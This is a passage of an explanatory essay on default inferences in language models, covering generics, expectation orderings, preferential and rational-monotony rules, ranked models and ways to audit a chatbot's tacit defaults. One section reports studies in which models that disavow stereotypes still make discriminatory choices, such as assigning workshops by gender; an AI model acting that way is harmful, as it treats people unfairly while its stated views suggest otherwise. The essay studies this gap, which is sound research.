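# Default inferences in language models: how to represent them and how to test for them

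## What a default inference is and how a model can show one

A user tells a language model that Tweety is a bird and asks whether Tweety flies. The model answers yes. The user adds that Tweety is a penguin and asks again, and the model answers no. The new fact led the model to drop its earlier conclusion, even though a penguin is still a bird.

"Tweety flies" was a default inference, a conclusion that a reasoner draws because it normally holds and withdraws when the case turns out to be exceptional. Linguists call the general statement behind it, "birds fly", a generic. It has no quantifier such as "all" or "most", and it can be true despite exceptions. An exception is a subkind, individual or circumstance for which the default conclusion fails, such as penguins or a bird with a broken wing. Owls are an instantiation, because the conclusion holds for them.

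Deductive logic has no room for this pattern. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, a property that logicians call monotonicity. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it as follows:

If Γ ▷ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ▷ φ

Here Γ and Δ are sets of sentences, φ is a single sentence, and ▷ stands for "entails". In Tweety's case, Γ contains "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", φ is "Tweety flies", and Δ contains "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins don't fly". Γ alone supports φ, but Γ and Δ together do not. Reasoning is called nonmonotonic when adding sentences can remove support for a conclusion in this way. Since around 1980, AI researchers have worked on formal rules to determine which conclusions should survive when sentences are added.

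The general statement itself survives the exchange. Someone who learns about penguins gives up "Tweety flies" and keeps "birds fly". A classical reasoner, who takes "birds fly" to mean that all birds fly, would have to give up the general statement as well, as Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) point out in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*

### Agreeing with a default, using it and acting on it

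A model's outputs can relate to the sentence "birds fly" in three ways. The model can affirm the sentence, draw conclusions from it when the prompt states it, and draw conclusions from it even when the prompt leaves it out.

Leidinger and colleagues asked seven models whether generic statements such as "Birds fly" were true. When a model accepted a statement, they added an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. Agreement fell significantly in every model, but it also fell after a supporting example ("Owls fly") and after unrelated statements. Leidinger and colleagues interpret the fall after exceptions as human-like, nonmonotonic reasoning. That reading is doubtful, because by their own account people still accept a generic after hearing of an exception, while a classical reasoner rejects it. In any case, the test measures only whether a model keeps agreeing with a generic,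 since no prompt asked whether a particular bird could fly.

A stated default is a rule of the form "Fs are Gs" that the prompt gives to the model, and the usual test is whether the model can use it to draw the right conclusions. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built conversations out of such rules, revealed further facts one at a time, and asked after each whether a given conclusion still held. Their categories have invented names such as "Kitylu". With real animals, a model could recall that penguins cannot fly and answer correctly without making any inference. The invented names prevent this, but they also mean that the results cannot show which rules a model would apply without being given them, since it has none about Kitylus.

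A tacit default is a rule that a model's outputs follow although no prompt has stated it. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) looked for tacit defaults about law and public institutions. The auditors asked chatbots short questions whose proper answer depends on where the user lives, but left out the country. A question about how much notice an employer must give would be of this kind. The auditors then coded by hand which jurisdiction each answer assumed. They deliberately avoided asking for opinions.

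Kirkpatrick and Sterken make a similar distinction in different terms. They use "default reasoning" only for inferences from the given premises. They call it commonsense reasoning when someone hears that John put his hand in a fire and concludes that the hand is hurt, because the premise does not include what fire does to hands. Their tests, on 28 models, cover only inferences from given premises.

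Use can occur without agreement, since a model can reason correctly about Kitylus while having no view on whether anything said about them is true. Agreement doesn't guarantee competent use either. Most of the models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested either struggled to tell a defeasible inference (one that further facts may overturn) from a deductive one, or took generics for universal statements. Such a model may well accept "birds fly" and then mishandle it as a premise. Sadhu and colleagues found that, within a single conversation, several of their nine models correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but still did not withdraw the conclusion.

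The case that matters most in practice is a model acting on a stereotype that it rejects when asked. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight models that express no prejudice when asked about it directly, and found discriminatory decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes. When asked who should lead which workshop, GPT-4 tended to give the one on weddings to Julia and the one on management to Ben. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations. The four models they tested were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that matched the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. The models ignored the ambiguity 95% of the time, but recognised it when a prompt pointed it out. A plausible explanation is that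 developers train chat models to reject stereotypes stated in the prompt, as they are in a direct question, but a request to assign workshops doesn't state one.

These are old models, but newer ones also show a gap between what they state and what they do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites work that documents the gap across model generations, along with other work in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in specific settings. Its own results are largely negative. Frontier models from three laboratories improved at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. An auditor who just asks a model to list its defaults is therefore likely to get a description of assistants in general.

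### Why a default is not just a majority

The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* are evidence against reading "Fs are normally Gs" as "most Fs are Gs" in the case of generics. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten are. "Books are paperbacks" is false, but "books are usually paperbacks" is true. People also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though only female ducks lay eggs.

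Prevalence is the share of a kind's members that have a property, or P(G | F) for kind F and property G. Cue validity is how strongly having the property indicates membership of the kind, or P(F | G) within some wider class such as birds. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes a question about each from earlier work with human participants. For prevalence, the respondent imagines meeting a duck and rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to lay eggs. For cue validity, the respondent imagines a bird that lays eggs and rates from −3 to +3 how likely it is to be a duck.

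"Mosquitoes carry malaria" has very low prevalence but high cue validity, since an insect that carries malaria is almost certainly a mosquito. "Canadians are right-handed" has high prevalence but low cue validity, since most people everywhere are right-handed. People accept the sentence about mosquitoes and reject the one about Canadians. Most of the larger models that Abassy and colleagues tested also reject the one about Canadians, though cue validity only partly explains such judgments.

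All this concerns whether people accept sentences. *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences* (Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg, 2009) tested whether their inferences about individuals also depart from prevalence. The 29 participants read statements such as "Quacky is a duck", without a generic, and rated "Quacky lays eggs" from −3 (confident it is false) to +3 (confident it is true), with 0 if they could not tell. At another stage, the same participants gave true-or-false judgments of most of the corresponding generics. A separate group of 17 estimated prevalence.

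| Type of statement | Example | Estimated prevalence | Accepted the generic | Inferred it of an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic of the kind, true of a minority | Lions have manes | 64% | 85% | 74% |
| True of a majority | Cars have radios | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Striking or dangerous | Pit bulls maul children | 33% | 75% | 53% |
| Common, but false as a generic | Canadians are right-handed | 60% | 43% | 36% |

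In the rows for lions and Canadians, participants gave the two types nearly the same prevalence but drew the inference about twice as often for the lion type. The sample was small. The estimates for manes and dangerous dogs were also well above the true figures, but this cannot explain the difference, because the estimates for the two types were nearly equal.

The same data show that accepting a generic and drawing the inference are separate acts for people too. Participants accepted striking generics three times in four but applied them to an individual only about half the time. Those who rejected a generic of the Canadian type still attributed the property to an individual in 23% of cases. *Generics as Expectations* (Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez, 2024) distinguishes generics that express what one can expect of a kind from diagnostic generics, which pick out what separates it from neighbouring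 kinds. This distinction helps explain the results, because people can accept a diagnostic generic and still have little reason to expect the property in the next member they meet.

### A working definition

For an auditor who sees only outputs, a definition of a tacit default has to leave out both the model's opinion of the generic and the frequencies in the world. The following one does:

*A model has the tacit default "Fs are normally Gs" if, when a prompt supplies only F, the model's outputs favour G over not-G, stably across wordings. Its exceptions are the additions to F that reverse or remove this preference.*

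Under this definition, a model can reject "Canadians are right-handed" and still have the default if it treats Joe the Canadian as right-handed. It can also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" without having the default that a particular mosquito carries malaria. The word "normally" describes a pattern in the model's outputs and does not imply that the pattern is accurate or that the model believes anything.

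To measure this, let p_w(G | F) be the share of outputs under wording w that commit to G, among those that commit to either G or not-G. The model has the default if p_w(G | F) is above one half for all or nearly all wordings in a reasonable range. The auditor chooses how far above one half it must be, and a threshold of 0.9 will find fewer and firmer defaults than one of 0.6. The range should include negatively worded questions ("Is Tweety unable to fly?"), because otherwise a model that tends to answer "yes" would seem to have a default about everything.

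An addition E reverses the default if p_w(G | F and E) falls below one half, as when "penguin" is added to the default that birds fly. It removes the default if the outputs no longer favour either side, or if most of them give no answer. The Nixon diamond illustrates removal. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Adding "Republican" removes the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist without establishing that he is not one.

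It is hard to give a model only F, because a prompt always has a language and a format, and often a system prompt (a hidden standing instruction from the developer that precedes the user's message). Any of these may act as an addition to F. The jurisdiction audit dealt with this by asking the same questions in English and in Chinese under the same system-prompt settings. If the assumed country changes with the language, then the language is part of F and the default is narrower than it first appeared.

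Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give evidence that capable models can meet the requirement of stability across wordings. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked 16 differently framed questions about each case, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. From a model's answers to some of the questions, they inferred a single number, a degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's answers to the others. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. None of the three domains is about generics, so the result makes it likely that strong models have stable defaults but doesn't establish any particular default.

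### What an auditor can collect

The easiest evidence to collect is a forced answer, which requires only ordinary access to a chatbot. The prompt restricts the model to "yes" or "no", and the auditor records the answer. Auditors often set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. The model then picks the most likely word each time, so repeated runs should agree. However, a bare "yes" does not show whether the model was almost certain or nearly indifferent, and a model with no default must still choose. Sadhu and colleagues avoid the second problem by allowing "unknown" as an answer. Leidinger and colleagues asked each question in three ways and kept the majority answer, which gives one label per item but hides any disagreement among the three.

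An auditor can estimate the strength of a preference by sampling repeatedly. The auditor leaves the temperature at a value such as 1, at which the model draws words in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, asks the same question many times, and counts the answers. If the true share is 80%, a hundred independent samples estimate it with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Every wording and every candidate exception needs its own hundred samples, so the method takes many queries. The auditor can also ask for longer texts, such as a story about Tweety or advice to a user on a contract, and look for what they presuppose. Writing such texts comes closest to acting on a default, but analyzing them requires a coding scheme and people or software to apply it consistently.

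Word probabilities make the sampling unnecessary where the auditor can get them. They require either a model whose weights are public or a provider that discloses the figures. With a one-word answer, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are the very quantities that repeated sampling at temperature 1 estimates. The auditor can also dispense with the question. Abassy and colleagues gave models the word "Mosquitoes" and computed the average log-probability of the continuation "carry malaria", which for a continuation of n words (strictly, word pieces) is

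(1/n) × [log p(w₁ | F) + log p(w₂ | F, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | F, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The negative logarithm of a probability is its surprisal, so a high average means the continuation has low surprisal. For generics, this measure agreed less well with people's ratings than the models' written answers did. Abassy and colleagues suggest that it also reflects word frequency, word length and how often people write such sentences. The same problem affects any comparison of G with not-G, because "fly" and "do not fly" differ in length and frequency whatever the subject of the sentence is.

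## Representing defaults by an ordering of expectations

An auditor who identifies defaults one at a time ends up with a list, such as "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly". The list alone does not settle whether Tweety the penguin flies, because Tweety is also a bird, and the first and last rules imply opposite conclusions. People follow the rule about penguins, and a formal account has to explain why. One explanation is that expectations differ in strength, and people give up the weaker ones first when a new fact conflicts with them.

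In 1994 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the logician David Makinson published a theory that derives default inferences from an expectation ordering, which ranks sentences by how firmly someone expects them. *The Role of Expectations in Reasoning* (Gärdenfors 1993) had already summarised the theory and discussed its weak points.

### Expectations as unstated premises

Everyday arguments leave out most of their premises. Someone who knows that a colleague is speaking at a conference assumes that the colleague is standing upright and is not red in the face. For Gärdenfors, such expectations work in an argument just as explicit premises do, except that we give them up when they conflict with an explicit premise. Suppose this person learns that the colleague is standing on their hands while speaking. This person gives up the expectation that the colleague is not red in the face but keeps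 the expectation that speakers who stand on their hands go red, and so concludes that the colleague is red in the face.

In general, a person who learns A concludes whatever follows logically from A together with as many of their expectations as are compatible with A. The deduction is classical logic. The new element is the choice of which expectations to keep, and the ordering determines that choice.

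The theory assumes that the reasoner accepts A. Gärdenfors shows that this assumption can fail, using interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with Uzbek villagers who could not read. Luria told one man that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man answered that he had only ever seen a black bear, and that nobody could say without having been there. Luria took such answers as a sign of weak logical reasoning. Gärdenfors thinks the man reasoned soundly but would not accept a stranger's statement as a premise. Tests of stated defaults in language models face the same ambiguity, because a wrong answer can come from poor reasoning or from a failure to treat the rule in the prompt as a premise.

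### The ordering and the definition of inference

Let A, B and C be sentences. A ≤ B means that B is at least as expected as A, and A < B means that B is strictly more expected. A ⊢ B means that A logically entails B. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". The conditional A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. Gärdenfors and Makinson require three things of the ordering:

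- Transitivity: if A ≤ B and B ≤ C, then A ≤ C.
- Dominance: if A ⊢ B, then A ≤ B.
- Conjunctiveness: for any A and B, either A ≤ A ∧ B or B ≤ A ∧ B.

Under dominance, a sentence cannot be more expected than one it entails, so "Tweety flies and sings" cannot be more expected than "Tweety flies". Under conjunctiveness, a conjunction is at least as expected as its less expected part. "Tweety flies and sings" is therefore exactly as expected as the less expected of "Tweety flies" and "Tweety sings".

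Degrees of expectation therefore cannot be probabilities. If two independent sentences each have a probability of 0.9, their conjunction has a probability of 0.81, which is lower than either. (Accounts that do use probability thresholds give up some of the rules below.)

The axioms also make any two sentences comparable. By conjunctiveness, either A ≤ A ∧ B or B ≤ A ∧ B. In the first case, dominance gives A ∧ B ≤ B, and transitivity then gives A ≤ B. In the second case, the same steps give B ≤ A.

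Write A ▷ C for "if A, normally C", meaning that someone who knows only A would conclude C by default. The definition of inference is

A ▷ C if and only if C ∈ Cn({A} ∪ {B : ¬A < B})

The set {A} contains only the premise, and the set {B : ¬A < B} contains every sentence that is more expected than the premise's negation. The sign ∪ merges the two sets, Cn stands for everything that follows logically from the merged set, and ∈ means "is a member of". In words, C follows by default from A if it follows logically from A together with every sentence that is more expected than not-A.

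The cut-off at ¬A guarantees that the expectations a person keeps never contradict what the person has just learned. Suppose that some of the kept sentences jointly entailed ¬A. By conjunctiveness, their conjunction is as expected as the least expected of them, so it is more expected than ¬A. But the conjunction entails ¬A, so by dominance it is at most as expected as ¬A. This is a contradiction, so the kept sentences cannot jointly entail ¬A.

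A shorter test gives the same results. A → C and A → ¬C can both be true only if A is false, so their conjunction is equivalent to ¬A, and ¬A is exactly as expected as the weaker of the two. It follows that, leaving aside conclusions that A entails by itself, A ▷ C holds exactly when

A → ¬C < A → C

Gärdenfors represents "Fs are normally Gs" as the claim that, for every individual b, "if b is an F, then b is a G" is more expected than "if b is an F, then b is not a G". If we also learn that b is an H, we compare the same two conditionals with "b is an F and an H" as their first part. The order can then reverse, in which case H marks an exception. The working definition of a tacit default has the same structure but uses shares of outputs instead of degrees of expectation.

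In the Nixon diamond, the two defaults are that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Dominance makes "if Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, he is a pacifist" at least as expected as "if Nixon is a Quaker, he is a pacifist". It also makes "if Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, he is not a pacifist" at least as expected as "if Nixon is a Republican, he is not a pacifist". The two defaults don't determine which of the sentences about Quaker Republicans is more expected. If they are tied, no conclusion about pacifism follows. But a person's ordering may put one above the other, and then that person will draw a conclusion.

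Gärdenfors also uses the ordering to explain the word "but". On his analysis, "A but B" is acceptable only where A would normally support ¬B, so a speaker who says "she is rich but ugly" presupposes that rich women are normally not ugly. This suggests looking for tacit defaults in a model's prose, since "it is a bird, but it cannot fly" reveals an expectation that nobody has asked about. However, the expectation behind a "but" depends on context. "John hates ice cream but so do I" points to an expectation that people in general like ice cream, while "John hates ice cream but I like it" reflects only a weak expectation just created by mentioning John.

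### Rules for default conclusions

An auditor can observe a model's conclusions but not an ordering behind them. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) started from the conclusions and asked which rules a sensible set of them should obey. The first six rules in the table define what they call preferential reasoning. They also argued for the seventh, rational monotony. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) developed its theory in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, where they call a set of default inferences rational if it obeys all seven rules.

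| Rule | Form | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ▷ A | Told that it is raining, one concludes that it is raining. |
| Left equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A ▷ C, then B ▷ C | "Ann and Bob are coming" supports the same conclusions as "Bob and Ann are coming". |
| Right weakening | If A ▷ B and B ⊢ C, then A ▷ C | Someone who expects a Monday train to be late and full expects it to be late. |
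| And | If A ▷ B and A ▷ C, then A ▷ B ∧ C | If a café is normally open on Saturdays and normally busy on Saturdays, it is normally open and busy then. |
| Or | If A ▷ C and B ▷ C, then A ∨ B ▷ C | If the party is normally great when John comes and normally great when Cathy comes, it is normally great when at least one of them comes. |
| Cautious monotony | If A ▷ B and A ▷ C, then A ∧ B ▷ C | Someone expects rain tonight and expects Fireball to win tomorrow's race. If it does rain, they still expect Fireball to win. |
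| Rational monotony | If A ▷ C, and A ▷ ¬B does not hold, then A ∧ B ▷ C | The party should be great, and nobody expects Peter to stay away. It should be great even if Peter comes. |

The last three examples are adapted from Kraus and colleagues. Language models can fail even a rule as simple as left equivalence, because their answers can change when a prompt lists the same facts in another order.

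The rule Cut follows from the first six rules: if A ▷ B and A ∧ B ▷ C, then A ▷ C. Together, Cut and cautious monotony mean that learning something one already expected does not change one's default conclusions. If birds normally have feathers, then "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a bird with feathers" must support the same default conclusions.

The table deliberately omits transitivity and contraposition, because a reasoner who applies either without restriction cannot allow for exceptions. Transitivity would lead from "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" to "penguins fly". Contraposition would restore full monotonicity in three steps. It takes A ▷ C to ¬C ▷ ¬A, right weakening then gives ¬C ▷ ¬(A ∧ B) for any B, and a second contraposition gives A ∧ B ▷ C, so no added fact could remove a conclusion. Particular cases of both patterns can still hold.

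Kraus and colleagues consider an objection to Or that reads A ▷ C as "if all I know is A, it is sensible to suppose C". Suppose people normally have no means of knowing whether a certain claim is true. Someone who knew that it was true would be in an unusual situation, as would someone who knew that it was false, and the same unusual conclusion might be sensible in both cases. The conclusion does not carry over to someone who knows only that the claim is either true or false, because knowing that is not unusual. They reply that this reading hides an extra "I know that" in the premise, which should be stated explicitly. The objection has some force for language models, because a prompt that contains A also shows that the user knew A and thought it worth mentioning.

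### Rational monotony

Cautious monotony requires a reasoner to keep a conclusion only when it learns a fact it already expected. Rational monotony extends this to any fact whose negation the reasoner did not expect. Kraus and colleagues value rational monotony because it limits how much a reasoner has to revise when it learns something new.

Lehmann and Magidor show why the first six rules are too weak without rational monotony. Suppose someone knows only that birds fly. The six rules do not allow the conclusion that green birds fly, because they leave open whether colour matters. With rational monotony, the conclusion follows unless the person also expects birds not to be green. Birds are normally not penguins, however, so learning that Tweety is a penguin contradicts an expectation. Rational monotony then does not require keeping the conclusion that Tweety flies.

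Rational monotony is also the most disputed of the seven rules. Gärdenfors discusses a counterexample adapted from the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg. Someone expects, with equal firmness, that Verdi was not French, that Bizet was French and that Satie was French. They then learn that Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, so one of the first two expectations must be wrong, though it is unclear which. They still conclude that Satie was French, because the new information doesn't involve him. They don't conclude that Bizet and Satie came from different countries, since Bizet may have been French after all. By rational monotony, they should therefore still think Satie was French if they also learn that he and Bizet were compatriots. But all three composers would then come from one country, so either Verdi was French or neither Bizet nor Satie was, and the person may no longer be willing to say that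 Satie was French.

This counterexample works only for someone who finds those two possibilities equally plausible, although the first makes one expectation false and the second makes two. A person who prefers to give up as few expectations as possible would conclude that Verdi was French, and would keep the conclusion about Satie, as rational monotony requires. Gärdenfors concludes more generally that if some matters are independent of each other, there may be no fact about which of two sentences is more expected, whereas the axioms make every pair comparable. Rational monotony and conjunctiveness must be accepted or rejected together, because the proof of each relies on the other.

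### Ranked models

A situation, in the logician's sense, settles every sentence of a language as true or false. A ranked model arranges situations in levels, with the most normal at the bottom. A ▷ C holds when C is true in all the most normal situations where A is true, meaning those on the lowest level that contains any. C may be false in A-situations on higher levels.

In their representation result, Lehmann and Magidor proved that a set of default inferences obeys all seven rules if and only if some ranked model generates it. If the language has finitely many atomic sentences, a finite model is enough.

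One half of the result is easy to check for rational monotony. Suppose that A ▷ C holds and A ▷ ¬B does not. Then B is true in at least one of the most normal A-situations, so the most normal situations with both A and B are on that same level and are all among the most normal A-situations. C is true in all of those, so A ∧ B ▷ C. The other half, that a ranking can be constructed from any set of inferences that obeys the rules, takes much longer to prove. Kraus and colleagues had proved a similar result for the first six rules alone. Those rules correspond to models in which two situations can be incomparable, meaning that neither is more normal than the other and they do not share a level.

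A ranked model also yields an expectation ordering, in which a sentence is more expected the higher the level at which it first becomes false. A conjunction first becomes false at the same level as its less expected conjunct, as conjunctiveness requires. The two formalisms therefore describe much the same structure, although expectation orderings rank sentences and ranked models rank situations.

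The representation result matters for an audit because the rules refer only to which conclusions a reasoner draws from which information. An auditor can check them on answers alone. A check of rational monotony might run as follows:

1. "Tweety is a bird. Does Tweety fly?" The model answers yes.
2. "Tweety is a bird. Is Tweety male?" The model answers that it cannot tell.
3. "Tweety is a male bird. Does Tweety fly?" The model has to answer yes.

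Any other answer to the third question violates the rule, and then no ranked model reproduces all three answers. The second question has to allow "unknown" because the rule applies only when the model does not expect the opposite. If the question had been about green birds, the model might have answered that Tweety is probably not green, and the rule would not have constrained the third answer. The auditor does not need to know whether birds really fly, so a model with false or offensive defaults could pass every such check.

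The rules exclude nearly all possible patterns of answers. Three atomic sentences give 2³ = 8 situations and 2⁸ = 256 sentences that differ in meaning, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 questions of the form "does A normally support C?". The yes-or-no answers can form 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ patterns, of which only 545,835 come from a ranking of all eight situations. If a model's answers satisfied the rules throughout, an auditor could replace the table of answers with one short ranking. In practice an auditor asks only a small share of the questions, and the answers vary from run to run, so passing the checks is evidence but not proof that a ranking fits all the answers. It also doesn't show that the model contains or uses anything like a ranking.

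### Birds and penguins in full

This example has three atoms, "it is a bird", "it is a penguin" and "it flies", and three rules: birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. Violating "birds fly" carries a penalty of 1, and violating either rule about penguins carries a penalty of 2. A situation's level is the largest penalty among the rules it violates, not the sum, and is 0 if it violates none.

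| Bird | Penguin | Flies | Rules violated | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | none | 0 |
| no | no | yes | none | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | none | 0 |
| yes | no | no | birds fly | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | birds fly | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| no | yes | no | penguins are birds | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | 2 |

The penalties follow from the rules, and each of the five situations with a penguin or a non-flying bird violates at least one rule. For "birds fly" to hold, the lowest level with any birds must contain only birds that fly, so the two situations with a flightless bird must be at level 1 or above. For the penguin rules to hold, the lowest level with any penguins must contain only penguins that are birds and do not fly. The only such situation is already at level 1 or above, so every other penguin situation must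 be at least one level higher, at level 2 or above.

Lehmann and Magidor give a mechanical way to find the penalties. If the three rules are read as strict conditionals, they imply that nothing is a penguin, since a penguin would have to fly and not fly. That makes "penguin" exceptional, so the two rules that begin with it go into a second, more serious group. The second group alone, read strictly, allows penguins to exist, so the procedure stops. "Birds fly" stays in the first group with a penalty of 1, and the rules in the second group have a penalty of 2. The more specific rule thus gets priority without anyone assigning it. For n rules, the procedure takes at most about n² checks of logical consistency, so a computer can work out the predicted answers for a test with many stated defaults.

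Other rankings also satisfy the three rules, such as one that moves the flying penguin up to level 3. The table shows the ranking that places every situation as low as the rules allow. Lehmann and Magidor call the resulting set of inferences the rational closure of the rules. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) explains the idea as a preference for rankings in which as many situations as possible are as plausible as the background knowledge permits. Lehmann and Magidor think a reasonable system should draw at least the conclusions in the rational closure, and may draw more as long as it still obeys the seven rules.

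The conclusions can now be read off the table of levels:

| What is known | Lowest level | Default conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| It is a bird | 0 | It flies and is not a penguin |
| It is a penguin | 1 | It is a bird and does not fly |
| It is a bird and a penguin | 1 | It does not fly |
| It is a bird that does not fly | 1 | None about whether it is a penguin |
| It flies | 0 | It is not a penguin; none about whether it is a bird |
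| It does not fly | 0 | It is neither a bird nor a penguin |

The fourth row makes a useful test question. Two situations share level 1, one with a penguin and one with some other flightless bird, so the three rules support neither answer. A language model that guesses "penguin" is using more than the three rules, probably because penguins are the best-known flightless birds. It would then be applying a tacit default in a test meant for stated ones.

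Facts that no rule mentions do not change the default conclusions. Adding the atom "it is green" splits every situation in two, and both halves stay on the same level. The lowest level with green birds is therefore level 0, where all of them fly. By the same reasoning, black penguins do not fly.

The expectation ordering gives the same results. When the premise is "it is a penguin", the cut-off is "it is not a penguin", which is first false at level 1. "If it is a bird, it flies" is also first false at level 1, so it is no firmer than the cut-off and is excluded. "If it is a penguin, it is a bird" and "if it is a penguin, it does not fly" are first false at level 2, so they remain. Together with the premise, they entail that it is a bird and does not fly. When the premise is "it is a bird", the cut-off is "it is not a bird", which is already false at level 0. Everything that holds throughout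 level 0 remains, including "if it is a bird, it flies".

The example also shows why a default is more than an ordinary conditional that normally holds. Level 0 contains no penguins, so "if it is a penguin, it flies" is trivially true throughout that level, and in that sense normally true. The default "penguins fly" still fails, because it depends on the most normal penguins, not the most normal situations overall. Kraus and colleagues emphasize this distinction and argue that several older formalisms for default reasoning do not clearly separate the two. The auditor's prompt should therefore state as a fact that Tweety is a penguin and then ask whether Tweety flies.

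The ranking oddly fails to support the conclusion that a flying penguin is a bird, because two situations with a flying penguin share level 2, and in one of them the penguin is not a bird. (Formal accounts differ on how much an exceptional case should keep of its kind's usual properties.) For this pair of kinds, there is a simple remedy, used by Kraus and colleagues, which is to treat "penguins are birds" as a strict constraint and remove every situation that violates it. That deletes the last two rows of the table of levels, and every remaining penguin is a bird.

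The seven rules and the 1994 theory also differ on strict constraints, as Georgatos points out in *Ordering-based Representations of Rational Inference*. The seven rules allow a reasoner to treat a sentence such as "I am the Queen of England" as impossible, although it is not a contradiction. In Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory, a reasoner can draw consistent conclusions from any premise that is not a contradiction. Georgatos proves that this difference disappears once the strict constraints count as part of the background logic. He also shows that different expectation orderings can generate the same inferences under the 1994 definitions. In his example, one ordering ranks an expectation equal to the logical truths and the other ranks it just below them. An auditor who works back from answers may therefore be unable to tell such orderings apart.

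### Where an ordering could come from

The levels in the worked example came from three written rules, but nobody writes down a model's tacit defaults, or a person's. Gärdenfors and Makinson show how to define the ordering from the inferences instead. A ≤ B holds if A ∧ B is a logical truth, or if someone who learned that A and B were not both true would no longer conclude A. The idea behind the second condition is that one gives up the less firmly held of two expectations, or both if they are tied. Gärdenfors dismisses this definition as an explanation, because the ordering was supposed to explain the inferences. But it is useful to an auditor who wants only to describe a model, and it is the starting point for recovering a ranking from the model's answers.

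Gärdenfors traces expectations to learning from experience. He thinks that much of this learning takes place below the level of sentences, and that part of it involves conceptual spaces, which represent things by their positions on dimensions such as colour, taste and shape. An individual apple is a point in such a space, and the concept "apple" is a region. The prototype, or most typical apple, is a point within that region. The closer two points are, the more similar the things they represent.

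Distances to the prototype give an ordering of expectations. A property that the prototype has is expected more firmly the farther the prototype is from the nearest apple without it. In an invented example, the prototype scores 8 out of 10 for sweetness and 9 for roundness, and an apple counts as sweet above 6 and as round above 4. The nearest apple that is not sweet is 2 units away and the nearest that is not round is 5 units away, so "it is round" is more expected than "it is sweet". Properties that the prototype lacks all rank lower. Among these, a property is more expected if the nearest apple that has it is closer, so a yellow apple is less surprising than a bitter one.

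New information changes the ordering in more than one way. Learning that a bird is a penguin replaces the bird prototype with the penguin prototype, so we no longer expect it to fly. Learning that an apple is green keeps the apple prototype but rules out red and yellow. It also makes "sour" more expected than "sweet", because green apples tend to be sour. On this view, an exception is a case whose description replaces the prototype or changes the expectations that go with it.

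The account also gives a reason to rely on prototypes. Speakers normally give as much relevant information as they can. If someone says only "bird", the listener can assume that nothing important sets this bird apart, since otherwise the speaker would have used a more specific word, such as "penguin". The same assumption is reasonable for a user's prompt to a language model.

Similarity to a prototype fits some of the evidence better than frequency does, such as the contrast Khemlani and colleagues found between maned lions and right-handed Canadians. A mane is plausibly part of the prototype of a lion, but right-handedness is hardly part of anyone's prototype of a Canadian.

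The distances are harder to justify. The illustration treated one unit of sweetness as equal to one unit of roundness, and a different choice of units could have reversed the result. The distances may also depend on frequency without our noticing. Flying should rank below having feathers among the properties of birds, and the obvious reason is that flightless birds are more common than featherless ones, which is a fact about frequency rather than similarity. The account also covers only the properties of objects so far, not expectations about events, such as what happens to a hand in a fire.

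A single distance measure makes every pair of properties comparable, but most people don't know enough to compare every pair. Few people could say whether running fast or kicking hard is more typical of an ostrich, or compare an expectation about an apple's size with one about the colour of its seeds. If such pairs are incomparable, the ordering is only partial, and rational monotony can fail while many of the other rules still hold. When a model's answers break rational monotony but obey the first six rules, the model may have no settled ranking between unrelated matters, so the failure isn't necessarily due to noise or poor reasoning.

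## Where formal accounts of defaults disagree

Rational closure is one way to derive a full set of default conclusions from a list of rules. Logicians have proposed others, which give different answers to simple questions about penguins, Quakers and lottery tickets. An auditor can ask a language model the same questions, and its answers are evidence about which account fits that model.

### Whether penguins keep their wings

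Suppose we add "birds have wings" to the rules that birds fly, penguins are birds and penguins do not fly. Most people would expect a penguin to have wings, since the rules make penguins exceptional only in not flying. This conclusion does not follow under rational closure. A flightless penguin already violates "birds fly", and one without wings also violates "birds have wings", which has the same penalty of 1. Only the largest penalty counts, so flightless penguins are at level 1 whether or not they have wings.

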